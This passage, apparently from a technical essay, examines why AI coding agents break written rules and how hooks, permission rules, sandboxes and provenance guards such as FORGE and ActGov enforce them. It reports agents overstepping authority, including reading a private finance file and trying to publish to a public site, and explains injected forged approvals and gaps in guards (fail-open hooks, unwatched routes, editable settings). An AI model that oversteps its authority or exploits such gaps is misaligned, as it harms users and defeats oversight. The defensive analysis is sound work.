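Agents sometimes break a rule because their instructions conflict. Suppose one line in a rules file forbids an agent from deleting production data without approval, and another requires it to finish migrations without interrupting anyone. If a migration requires a deletion, the agent must break one of the two rules, and the file doesn't specify which. Different agents may choose differently. When two rules conflicted in an experiment reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), three agents kept to the task, while Codex followed the rule that added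 to it.

Agents often break a rule when following it would prevent them from completing their task, as Yang and colleagues found with bans on AI contributions. The pressure can also be milder, as when following the rule only takes more effort because the permitted route has several steps and a forbidden shortcut has one.

Policy writers can prevent some of these failures by stating which instruction has priority. The sentence that Xu and Wu added did this for one kind of conflict. But writers can set priorities only for conflicts they foresee, and several people usually write the instructions in one context.

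### The model decides that the action is allowed

Many rules require judgment. The rule about production data makes an exception for approved deletions, so the agent has to decide what counts as approval. If the user has written "clean up whatever is blocking the migration", the agent may treat that as permission to drop a table. In that case it has applied the rule but misjudged the exception. If no rule mentions an action, the agent must infer from the request whether the user would allow it.

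In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents get such judgments wrong. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' authorisation into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and software development. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The request covers reading the forum but not posting a reply from the user's account.

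Zhang and colleagues left both the authorised and the unauthorised route open, so an agent never had to overstep to finish the job. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any unauthorised proposal. The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, each at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. A language model judged the results. In 97 of 100 runs, it agreed with a human reviewer about whether the agent had overstepped.

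Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a target figure in its own workspace, but it went on to search the user's home directory and read a private finance file.

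The 19.2% figure reflects how well agents infer limits that nobody has spelled out, not how often they break written prohibitions, because Zhang and colleagues kept any warning against the unauthorised action out of the text the agent could see. It also doesn't show how often agents overreach in everyday use, since every task was built around a situation likely to lead an agent to overreach, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applied. The study may also miss some overreach because it counts only the actions listed in advance for each task.

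Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but the researchers did not randomly assign which agents asked, so general caution might explain both asking and staying within bounds. The simulated user also replied every time, while real users may tire of questions.

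### Planted text competes with the rule

In a prompt injection, the planted text may order a forbidden action or mislead the agent about what it is allowed to do, for example with a forged approval. A forged approval is especially dangerous for a rule such as the one about production data, because an agent that accepts it can break the rule while treating its condition as met. Training models to rank instructions above tool results makes both kinds of attack harder but does not rule them out.

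Zhang and colleagues compared planted text with ordinary pressures in 87 pairs of tasks that were otherwise alike. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with planted text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, such as a confusing request. With planted text, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 11.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 24.9%, so models differ considerably in how well they resist it. Agents often overstep without any attacker, but the comparison doesn't show that attacks are less dangerous. The planted texts were fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works and can aim for the most damaging action available.

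### What an agent's confession shows

Users often ask an agent why it broke a rule. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), when Yue asked her agent whether it remembered the instruction not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is poor evidence of what happened, even though it reads like a person admitting that they knew the rule and ignored it.

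The model generates its answer like any other text, from whatever is in its context at the time. That includes the user's question, which in Yue's case restated the rule and implied that the agent had broken it. A model can agree with both points even if the rule was not available to it when it acted. If Yue is right that the summary lost her instruction, the agent's claim to remember it is evidence only that it could use the wording of her question. The model also has no record of the computation that led to the deletion. At most it can reread the messages, tool calls and written reasoning still in its context and give a plausible account of them.

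Agents can also break rules they are able to state. In McMillan's experiment, agents that mentioned the required comment still left it out of more than a quarter of the functions.

To find out why an agent broke a rule, an investigator needs the agent's context from just before the action. A harness can save this context. If the rule is missing from the context, the agent could not have consulted it. If the rule is there, the investigator can run the same situation many times with and without a suspected cause, as Wang and colleagues did when they restated the rule after the summary.

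### The case for written policies

Written policies can still be useful despite these failures. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of research on securing coding agents, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that agents could complete without doing anything extra. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when it did not. The true rate with the statement may still be above zero, because the test was finite, and the survey warns that the agent may be reacting to a familiar kind of sentence instead of understanding the limits of the task. But the result supports writing the limits down, particularly since Zhang and colleagues found so much overreach where nobody had written them down.

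There is also some evidence that newer models follow policies better. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks without help in 4% of runs, while the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 92% in the same harness. GPT-5.5 also disclosed its involvement more often, but neither model refused banned work without help. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4. These results compare two pairs of models on particular rules, so they do not establish a general trend.

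Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Across the 24 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share of tasks an agent completed did not correlate with how often it overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but in the same harness and at the same high reasoning effort, Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs, the lowest rate in the study, and GLM in 26.6%.

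The value of an imperfect policy depends on how much damage a single violation can do. Suppose a written policy cuts overreach from 17% of tasks to 1%. Over 200 tasks, the expected number of incidents falls from 34 to 2, which is a large benefit if each one takes an hour to undo. But if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That is far too high if one incident could permanently destroy a company's production data.

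## How command and file guards decide

Claude Code offers hooks and permission rules to stop deletions that a written policy fails to prevent. Permission rules are lines in a settings file that allow a kind of tool call, deny it or require the user's approval, and the harness evaluates them itself.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent finishing a migration generates the following command. The `psql` program sends statements to a database, and `prod-db` is the production server.

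```
psql -h prod-db -c "drop table orders"
```

The documentation from Anthropic describes what happens next:

1. The harness holds the call back and describes it as structured data. The description includes the tool's name (`Bash`, for shell commands), its arguments (here, the text of the command) and the current folder.
2. The harness picks out the hooks registered for that tool and runs them in parallel, passing the description to each one.
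3. Each hook returns "deny", "ask", "allow" or no decision. If several hooks answer, the most restrictive answer applies.
4. Unless a hook has denied the call, the harness compares it with the permission rules.
5. If no hook or rule has settled the matter, the session's permission mode does. In Manual mode the harness asks the user, except about commands it recognises as read-only, such as `ls`. In auto mode a classifier decides.
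6. If the answer is "deny", the harness drops the call and gives the model the reason in place of a result.

In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
decide(call):
    answers = run every hook that matches the call
    if a hook answered "deny":       DENY, with the hook's reason
    if a deny rule matches:          DENY
    if a hook answered "ask"
       or an ask rule matches:       ASK the user
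    if a hook answered "allow"
       or an allow rule matches:     ALLOW
    otherwise:                       use the permission mode's default
```

A hook for the rule about production data could look like this:

```
protect_production(call):
    if the command contains "prod-db" and "drop table":
        DENY, "Deleting production data needs the owner's approval."
    otherwise: no decision
```

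For the command above, the hook finds both phrases and returns "deny". The harness never reaches the permission rules, and the agent receives the message about approval, which it can pass on to the user.

If the agent drops the same table on the test server, `test-db`, the hook makes no decision because the command doesn't contain `prod-db`. No deny or ask rule matches either. If the developer has added the allow rule `Bash(psql -h test-db *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text, the command runs. Without that rule, the harness would ask the user in Manual mode, because the hook has not approved the command. Anthropic's sample hook, which looks only for "drop table", would have blocked this harmless command too.

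If the hook returned "ask" instead of "deny" in a session that cannot show a prompt, such as one run by an unattended background agent, the harness would still deny the call unless another hook answered the request.

### Which rule wins

Permission rules often overlap. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command of the cloud tool `aws` also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. An author who wants an exception must narrow the deny rule.

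Deny rules also override allow rules when the two come from different sources. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings overrides an allow rule in the other. A hook that returns "allow" does not override a deny or ask rule, and Anthropic says the same about the Agent SDK, its kit for building other agents. A hook that returns "deny" blocks the action even in the mode that skips all permission prompts. When a repository includes its own settings file, Claude Code applies the file's deny rules immediately but its allow rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

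The one exception is a mod, an extension that runs inside Claude Code's own process. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused. By default, it cannot do this if the machine has managed settings or the session is logged in to a company plan. On a private machine with neither, an installed mod is therefore part of the enforcement mechanism in Anderson's sense, and the user has to trust it as much as the guard.

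*Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, a blog post about the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, describes a sandbox that by default confines writing to the project folder and turns off the network. Users can add hooks. A built-in function, `is_dangerous_command`, then sends a few well-known commands to the user for approval, including forced deletions, `git reset` and `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights). According to the post, the list is short because every needless prompt would reach every Codex user.

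In the running example, the default Codex sandbox would stop the agent from dropping the production table because the agent could not reach the database server, even to run a harmless query. Opening the network for the migration removes that protection, and the post's list of commands for the built-in check does not include database deletions. The developer would then need a hook or a restricted credential.

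### Allow lists and deny lists

A deny list blocks specified commands and lets through any that its author did not foresee. An allow list permits only specified commands, so it lets fewer harmful commands through but also holds up more harmless ones. Claude Code supports both lists at once and, in Manual mode, asks the user about most actions that neither list covers.

When a call matches a rule only in part, Claude Code reads deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly:

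| Situation | Deny rule | Allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| One line joins several commands | Applies if any part matches | Every part must be allowed or read-only |
| The line first sets a variable | Still applies | Applies only if the variable is on a list of safe ones |
| The path is a link to another file | Applies if either path matches | Applies only if both match |
| The rule names a folder, such as `secrets/**` | Applies at any depth below the current folder | Applies only directly inside the current folder |

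For example, a developer may have allowed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. If the agent joins that command to a database deletion on one line, the allow rule does not cover the deletion.

Destructive Command Guard, an open-source hook written in Rust, is mainly a deny list. According to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, it has fifty packs of patterns. The packs for the file system, Git and disks are always on, but users must switch on those for particular databases and cloud services. Someone who installs it to protect a PostgreSQL database but keeps the defaults would have no patterns for database deletions. The tool also accepts exceptions, such as deleting build output that the next build will recreate. This is more convenient than Claude Code's strict order, but an exception that is too broad lets through destructive commands that the pattern would have blocked.

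### Matching text and parsing commands

The simplest guards search the command for a phrase. Claude Code first splits a line into its separate commands and removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which only starts another command with a time limit. It then compares each part with the permission rule's pattern.

The rules still match a command's wording, and Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to one website fails to match when an option comes before the address. If an allow rule fails this way, the user gets one extra prompt, but a deny rule that fails to match doesn't block the command it was meant to stop.

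A guard can reduce these failures by parsing the command to work out which program it runs, with which options and on what. cc-safety-net, a hook that works with seven agents, does this, so the order of the options doesn't affect it. It also follows up to ten levels of commands passed from one shell or interpreter to another. The blog post takes these descriptions from the project's own page and gives no measured miss rate for cc-safety-net or Destructive Command Guard. More parsing also requires more code, which moves a guard further from meeting Anderson's size condition.

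Even a good parser has to tell code that will run from text that merely mentions it. Consider two commands:

```
git commit -m "remove the drop table step"
psql -h prod-db -c "drop table orders"
```

A Git commit message and a database command can both contain "drop table" inside quotation marks. Git stores the words as a description of a change, while the database executes them. A guard therefore has to account for what each program does with the text it receives. If it treats all quoted text as code, it will block the harmless commit, and if it ignores quoted text, it will miss the deletion.

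Another complication is that the shell runs any command written inside `$( )` before the command that contains it, even within double quotation marks. Claude Code checks inside this construction, so if a rule requires confirmation for `git clean`, which deletes files that Git is not tracking, it also applies to `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, although `echo` by itself only prints text. Destructive Command Guard scans scripts written directly into a command, as well as heredocs, which are blocks of text supplied to a command that may pass them to a shell to run. Any program might execute its input, so no list of such cases can be complete.

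### When the check itself fails

A hook is a program, so it can crash, run out of time or be missing because someone mistyped its path. A guard that blocks the action when this happens fails closed, and one that allows it fails open.

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default. If a hook script exits with code 2, the harness blocks the call. If it exits with code 1, the usual signal for an error on Unix systems, the harness shows a notice and goes on to apply the permission rules. A developer who follows the Unix convention can therefore write a guard that detects a forbidden command and reports an error without blocking it. A script that hangs also fails to block the call once it reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes for most hooks.

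Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block", which blocks the call if a command hook fails or times out. Anthropic suggests testing this by registering the hook with its script missing and asking the agent to run `ls`. If the harness blocks the command, the hook fails closed.

The permission rules are more cautious than the hooks. When Claude Code cannot fully parse a shell command, it does not count the command as read-only and asks for approval. In Manual mode, it also always asks for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters.

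Destructive Command Guard fails open when it times out or cannot parse a command, while cc-safety-net has a strict mode that fails closed. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* recommends failing open when a developer is watching, because the developer is the last safeguard, and failing closed in unattended runs. The advice to fail open depends on the developer getting a prompt. After a hook fails open, Claude Code asks for approval only if the rules and the permission mode require it. If an allow rule covers every shell command, the command runs without a prompt, before the developer can read it.

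If a hook fails closed, a broken script can stop every shell command until someone repairs it, and an agent may not be able to make the repair because it would need the shell. That risk is not worth taking for a hook that only checks code style, but it probably is for the hook on production data, provided that the hook runs only for database commands.

### What the model learns from a refusal

A useful refusal message names the rule and a permitted alternative. Otherwise the agent has to guess why the command failed, and it may retry a blocked deletion in another form. Similarly, if the user rejects a call and adds a comment, the model receives the comment and continues. If the user rejects a call in the main conversation without commenting, the harness ends the agent's turn.

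In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the agent does not plan to use it and there is no call to refuse. A narrower rule, such as one against certain shell commands, leaves the tool in place and refuses matching calls when the agent makes them.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that agents can recover from refusals. Their guard, FORGE, blocks a forbidden action and returns structured feedback. They tested it on 164 customer-service tasks with three models, running each task four times with the guard and four times without. The agent had the written policy in both conditions. With the guard, the share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The guard enforced business rules that the tasks required, so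 blocking a wrong refund could help an agent complete the task correctly. The comparison does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the block. A guard that forbids something the agent needs would not be expected to raise the completion rate.

An explanation can also help an agent that is following planted instructions, because it reveals what the check looks for. A message can limit this by stating the rule ("deleting production data needs approval") without revealing the pattern that triggered the check.

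### Path rules and sandboxes

File guards can check a file's definite location, which is easier than checking what a command means. But an agent can reach the same location in several ways, and path rules and sandboxes cover different ones.

A path rule is a permission rule about files. In Claude Code, `Edit(./backups/**)` in the deny list stops the built-in editing tools from changing anything in the `backups` folder. A `Read` rule in the deny list stops the built-in reading tools from reading a file and also stops the main editing tools from changing it. The harness applies path rules to shell commands that it recognises as reading or writing a named file, such as `cat`, and to files that a command sends its output to. It cannot apply them to a Python script that opens the file itself, because the path may not appear in the command.

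When a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents into the prompt without calling a tool, so hooks on the reading tool don't run. A path rule that denies `Read` still applies.

A path rule can protect a different folder from the one its author intended. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, not the project's `secrets` folder, because the single leading slash refers to the settings' location. Authors should therefore test path rules on a real file.

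A sandbox restricts the shell command and every process it starts. When the Python script tries to open a protected file, the operating system blocks it, however the script got the path. Codex uses the confinement features built into each operating system, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

In Claude Code, the sandbox does not govern the built-in reading tool, as the University of Vermont points out, since that tool runs within the harness. The two controls therefore cover for each other:

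| How the agent reaches the file | Path rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reading or editing tool | Covered | Not covered |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | Covered | Covered |
| Script that opens the file itself | Not covered | Covered |
| Tool on an MCP server | Not covered, though a rule can deny the whole tool | Not covered |

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code merges the paths in the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a single `Edit` denial for the backup folder restricts both the editing tools and the scripts that the agent runs. However, the University of Vermont tells its staff and students that users cannot undo a denial in managed settings but can widen the sandbox's read access, because a sandbox rule that allows reading overrides one that denies it.

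A sandbox also cannot distinguish actions by their purpose. It normally lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder, so the agent can delete all the source code there. It can block connections to the production server, but it cannot allow queries while blocking deletions, because both use the same connection.

Turning on the sandbox can also remove a check. By default, Claude Code then runs sandboxed shell commands without asking, even if a rule requires approval for all shell commands, because the sandbox is meant to make the prompt unnecessary. More specific rules still apply, so a developer who relied on the general prompt to catch database deletions would need to add an ask rule for `psql`.

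### Rules about earlier events

The checks described so far examine one call at a time, but some harm comes only from a combination of calls. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to email someone outside the company. A guard that checks only the current call can block either action entirely, but it cannot specifically block the agent from emailing out what it has just read. To do that, the guard needs a record of earlier events and how they are connected.

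FORGE keeps such a record by logging each message, tool call and result, and linking each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier and email the summary. The document contains planted instructions to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads it, opens a confidential file and tries to send the email. By then, the record links the email to both the supplier's document, which FORGE has labelled untrusted, and the confidential file, which it has labelled sensitive.

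The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The rule for this case is one line:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The guard must refuse an action that sends something outside if untrusted content may have influenced it and sensitive data may have gone into it. Under further rules, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The label for secrets spreads in the same way, so a summary of a summary of a confidential file still counts as sensitive. Before each action, FORGE waits until the record is up to date, derives everything that follows from the facts and checks for a denial. As in Claude Code, a denial overrides any permission.

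The record also lets a guard check the "without approval" condition in the rule about production data. Palumbo and colleagues give a rule that denies a protected call when there is no approval. In the running example, the protected call would be a deletion on the production server. The approval would have to come from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a ticket system, because otherwise the agent could supply its own approval.

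FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the guard and the record is accurate. If a link is missing from the record, the rule can't account for that influence. FORGE therefore records too many links rather than too few, treating each message from the model as dependent on everything in the model's context at that point. As a result, once an agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret, the example rule would block even an email to a customer that only confirms a meeting time.

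In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with a defence that only repeats the user's request in the prompt. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With an older and stricter method of tracking information, it was only 33.2%. In a smaller test on the supplier's document, the agent sent out the secret in all five trials with a written warning and in none with FORGE. This test covered one attack on one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it works.

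*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by checking where each argument of a call came from. An account number in a payment is harmless if the user typed it but suspicious if it came from an email. The guard, also called ActGov, describes every proposed call with a fixed set of facts, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some of them, such as whether the action sends data out, and a language model fills in others, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The guard then decides by applying fixed rules to these facts.

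Some ActGov rules limit the agent to the tools that the user's task requires. Others apply to every task, including one that forbids outbound network actions derived from untrusted content. A third set adds conditions when something is uncertain, such as requiring the user's approval if it is unclear whether a tool call is aimed at the intended target.

Because the facts have finitely many values, a program can check the rules before anyone uses them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues use Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for any combination of facts that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. They deploy the rules only when no such combination exists. This check shows that the rules are consistent with the requirement, but the model can still label an argument incorrectly in a live session, and a wrong label can lead a correct rule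 to the wrong decision.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, ActGov kept successful attacks to 0.7% or less across four models, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 76.7% to 60.0%. The developers had refined the rules on half of the benchmark's attacks and tested them on the other half. When they used rules refined on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. Those rules blocked nearly everything unfamiliar, so a company would probably have to refine them again for its own tools.

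Both systems rely mainly on where the data came from, but they determine this in opposite ways. FORGE assumes that anything in the context may have influenced the action, so its label is hard to evade but spreads widely. ActGov uses a model to judge where the particular argument came from, which can let the email about the meeting through, but the model may judge wrongly.

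## Where guards fail

A guard must decide on each tool call using only what has happened so far, so there are rules that no guard can enforce. Guards can enforce many other rules in principle, but a particular guard may not cover every route to the forbidden effect, or may not be running.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and reference monitors both work this way. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

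1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs the program might have produced.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation also breaks it. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has some first i steps, written σ[..i], such that every run beginning with σ[..i] also breaks the rule.

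A monitor can enforce a safety property such as "never delete the orders table" by halting the agent just before the single step that would violate it. It can't do this for "eventually report the result of the migration", which is not a safety property. An agent that has made 10,000 tool calls without reporting could still report on the next one, so there is never a step at which the rule is definitely broken.

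Adding a deadline to a duty to report turns it into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. The monitor can enforce a limit of 20 tool calls by halting the agent before the twenty-first, but it can't enforce a limit of ten minutes because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar contrast to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. Even the 20-call limit doesn't guarantee a report, because an agent that is halted before it reports hasn't broken the rule.

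Developers can approximate a duty by blocking later actions until it is done. In an example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, the monitor lets the seller do nothing except provide the service. The seller can still stop, so the customer may never be served. A guard could likewise prevent an agent from closing a migration ticket until a report exists. This gives an agent that is trying to finish its task a reason to write the report, but the agent may still crash or give up. The guard can check that the report exists but usually not that it is true. If the reporting service is down, the agent can't close the ticket even if the migration succeeded.

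The first condition excludes exact rules about the flow of information. A secret influenced an email if the email would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot check this because it observes only one run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule. FORGE, for example, treats everything in the context as a possible influence, so it can block a harmless email.

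### Monitors that change actions

Guards for agents rarely halt the whole program. In Claude Code, the harness usually drops the forbidden call and the agent carries on. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions, insert new ones, or do both. They call one that can do both an edit automaton. They require that a monitor's output always obey the rule, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it.

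The extra powers do not always let a monitor enforce more. Ligatti and colleagues proved that all of these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties if the program may attempt its actions in any order and the monitor must let through each action of an obedient run before considering the next. Monitors can enforce more only if they may delay or change actions while keeping the result equivalent to the original.

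One example is a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good response to a passenger who boards first. If it lets the passenger on, the ticket may never appear, and if it stops the passenger, it may be stopping someone who was about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions can add "show ticket to driver" before boarding, which does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later.

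Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert a missing action if it lacks data the action needs, such as a password. A harness could automatically report which commands ran during a migration, for example, but it couldn't supply the agent's reasons for choosing them.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical preprint, applies this line of work to agents. To enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, an edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A guard that must allow or block each call before it runs can't do this. It can't take back a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed it. Holding the payment back would often fail in practice too, because an agent normally waits for the result of one call before making the next.

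Ray proves that such a guard can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one call with another. The guard also needs enough memory to distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. It needs a running total for each recipient to enforce a daily spending cap, but to enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access" it needs to record only whether the user has revoked access.

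### Rules that depend on a judgment

These results assume that the guard always gets correct answers about the facts a rule mentions. That is realistic for a spending cap but not for another of Ray's examples, a rule against emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A program can look up the recipient but has to estimate whether the text contains personal data.

For any fixed information about a call, each miss rate has a lowest possible false block rate. Ray derives this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. No combination of judges using the same information can beat it. More informative evidence can lower the limit, but doesn't always.

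As with written policies, errors add up. If a guard misses 5% of forbidden calls and an agent makes 20 independent forbidden calls in a session, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

Ray tested the effect of guaranteeing a maximum miss rate by having 23 models judge 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious. With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibration method set every judge to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges' quality, because calibrating on half of the malicious instructions provides only 17 or 18 examples, and the method in its standard form needs at least 19 to guarantee 5%. At a target of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked nearly four in five of the harmless ones.

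A guard's performance is also hard to predict from old logs, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guard and get identical scores from the judge. After a block, one ends safely while the other tries a new forbidden action. A developer who replays old logs through the guard cannot tell the two systems apart.

Ray therefore ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions without a guard and with each of two guards:

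| Guard | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict guard stopped most attacks, but it also made the agent fail more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The light guard caused few such failures, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a guard, so the effect on task completion might be quite different for a stronger agent.

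In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict guard and 5 succeeded only with it. For the light guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. However, chance differences between runs could explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a guard, unless the agent was deterministic.

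An attacker who cannot alter the judge may still be able to alter the text it evaluates. Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to that text and left the requested action unchanged. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

Even a small increase in a guard's miss rate can undermine a guarantee. Suppose tests without an attacker show that at most a share δ of sessions will go wrong. If planted text can raise the miss rate at each step by up to η, the guarantee for a session of n steps weakens to δ + nη. If δ is 5%, η is 2 percentage points and a session has 20 steps, the bound rises from 5% to 45%. A stricter threshold can restore the original guarantee if η is known and small enough, but the guard will then block more harmless calls.

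To resist planted text, a judge must also consider who gave an instruction. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical calls, in which the instruction came from the user in one version and a tool's output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

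### Routes the guard does not watch

Even a guard with an exact, enforceable rule can fail if the agent can achieve the forbidden effect in a way the guard doesn't cover. Schneider warns that to enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, a designer must identify every way of sending a message, including ones buried deep in the system.

An agent with no hostile intent can still try a route that a guard doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent at the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier stopped it, but a guard that checked only access to the drive would not have.

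The usual remedy is to restrict the agent's whole process, so that the limits apply whichever route the agent takes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that when Claude operates other applications through the screen, it works on the real desktop. According to Anthropic, a container or virtual machine that holds the whole Claude Code process also covers file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

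A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic warns that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Even with both, the agent can leak data through any site it is allowed to contact. Claude Code's network filter checks the name of the requested site but not the contents of encrypted traffic. If a developer allows a large site that hosts many people's files, the agent may be able to upload data there as well as download it.

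Sandboxing also blocks legitimate work. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can initially write only to the project folder, so deployment and package tools that store files elsewhere fail until the user grants access. The first connection to each website also requires approval. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. If administrators disable this option, the agent can't use incompatible tools unless someone lists them as exceptions.

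### When a command's text and effect differ

A guard that checks only a command's text may approve a program without examining what it will do. For example, a developer might allow the command that runs a project's tests. That command executes whatever is in the test files, so an agent that edits those files can change what the approved command does.

The same problem arises with programs that start other programs. Anthropic warns that an allow rule for a tool that sets up a development environment may cover any command the tool runs. Claude Code has built-in protection against some of these cases. For example, a general allow rule for a file-search program doesn't cover the options that delete the files it finds.

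A sandbox is the stronger remedy because it restricts the running process, whatever the command is called. Developers can also write a separate rule for each command that the environment tool may run. Such narrow rules don't cover new variations of a command, so the agent has to wait for approval, and the job stops if nobody is available to give it.

### Permitted tools with forbidden arguments

A guard that only allows or denies a tool can't catch the error when an agent needs the tool but gives it a wrong value. An agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The agent needed a tool for assigning roles, so this kind of guard would have either blocked the correct call or allowed the wrong one.

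Claude Code can deny a tool call based on an argument's value, but these rules miss some cases. They match the value only as the agent wrote it, so a rule that gives a model's short name doesn't match the model's full identifier. They can't match a value nested inside another. They also don't match when the agent omits the argument, even if the tool's default is the forbidden value.

A credential with limited rights avoids these problems, because the service itself refuses the forbidden operation. In the billing example, the agent's account could be allowed to grant read-only roles but no others. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Schneider argues that application-specific rules can apply this principle more precisely than rules about files and other operating-system objects.

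An agent given a limited account may still find a more powerful credential. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including files that hold keys for cloud services and remote login. Anthropic advises organisations to deny access to the folders containing these files, but this can block legitimate work, since an agent that can't read the cloud keys may be unable to run a deployment that uses them. Limited accounts also cause delays, because someone has to extend the account's rights whenever a task needs more.

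### Guards that the agent can change

Anderson, Schneider, and Ligatti and colleagues all require a tamper-proof monitor. This requirement is hard to meet with coding agents because their job is to edit files, and the guard's settings are often files on the same machine.

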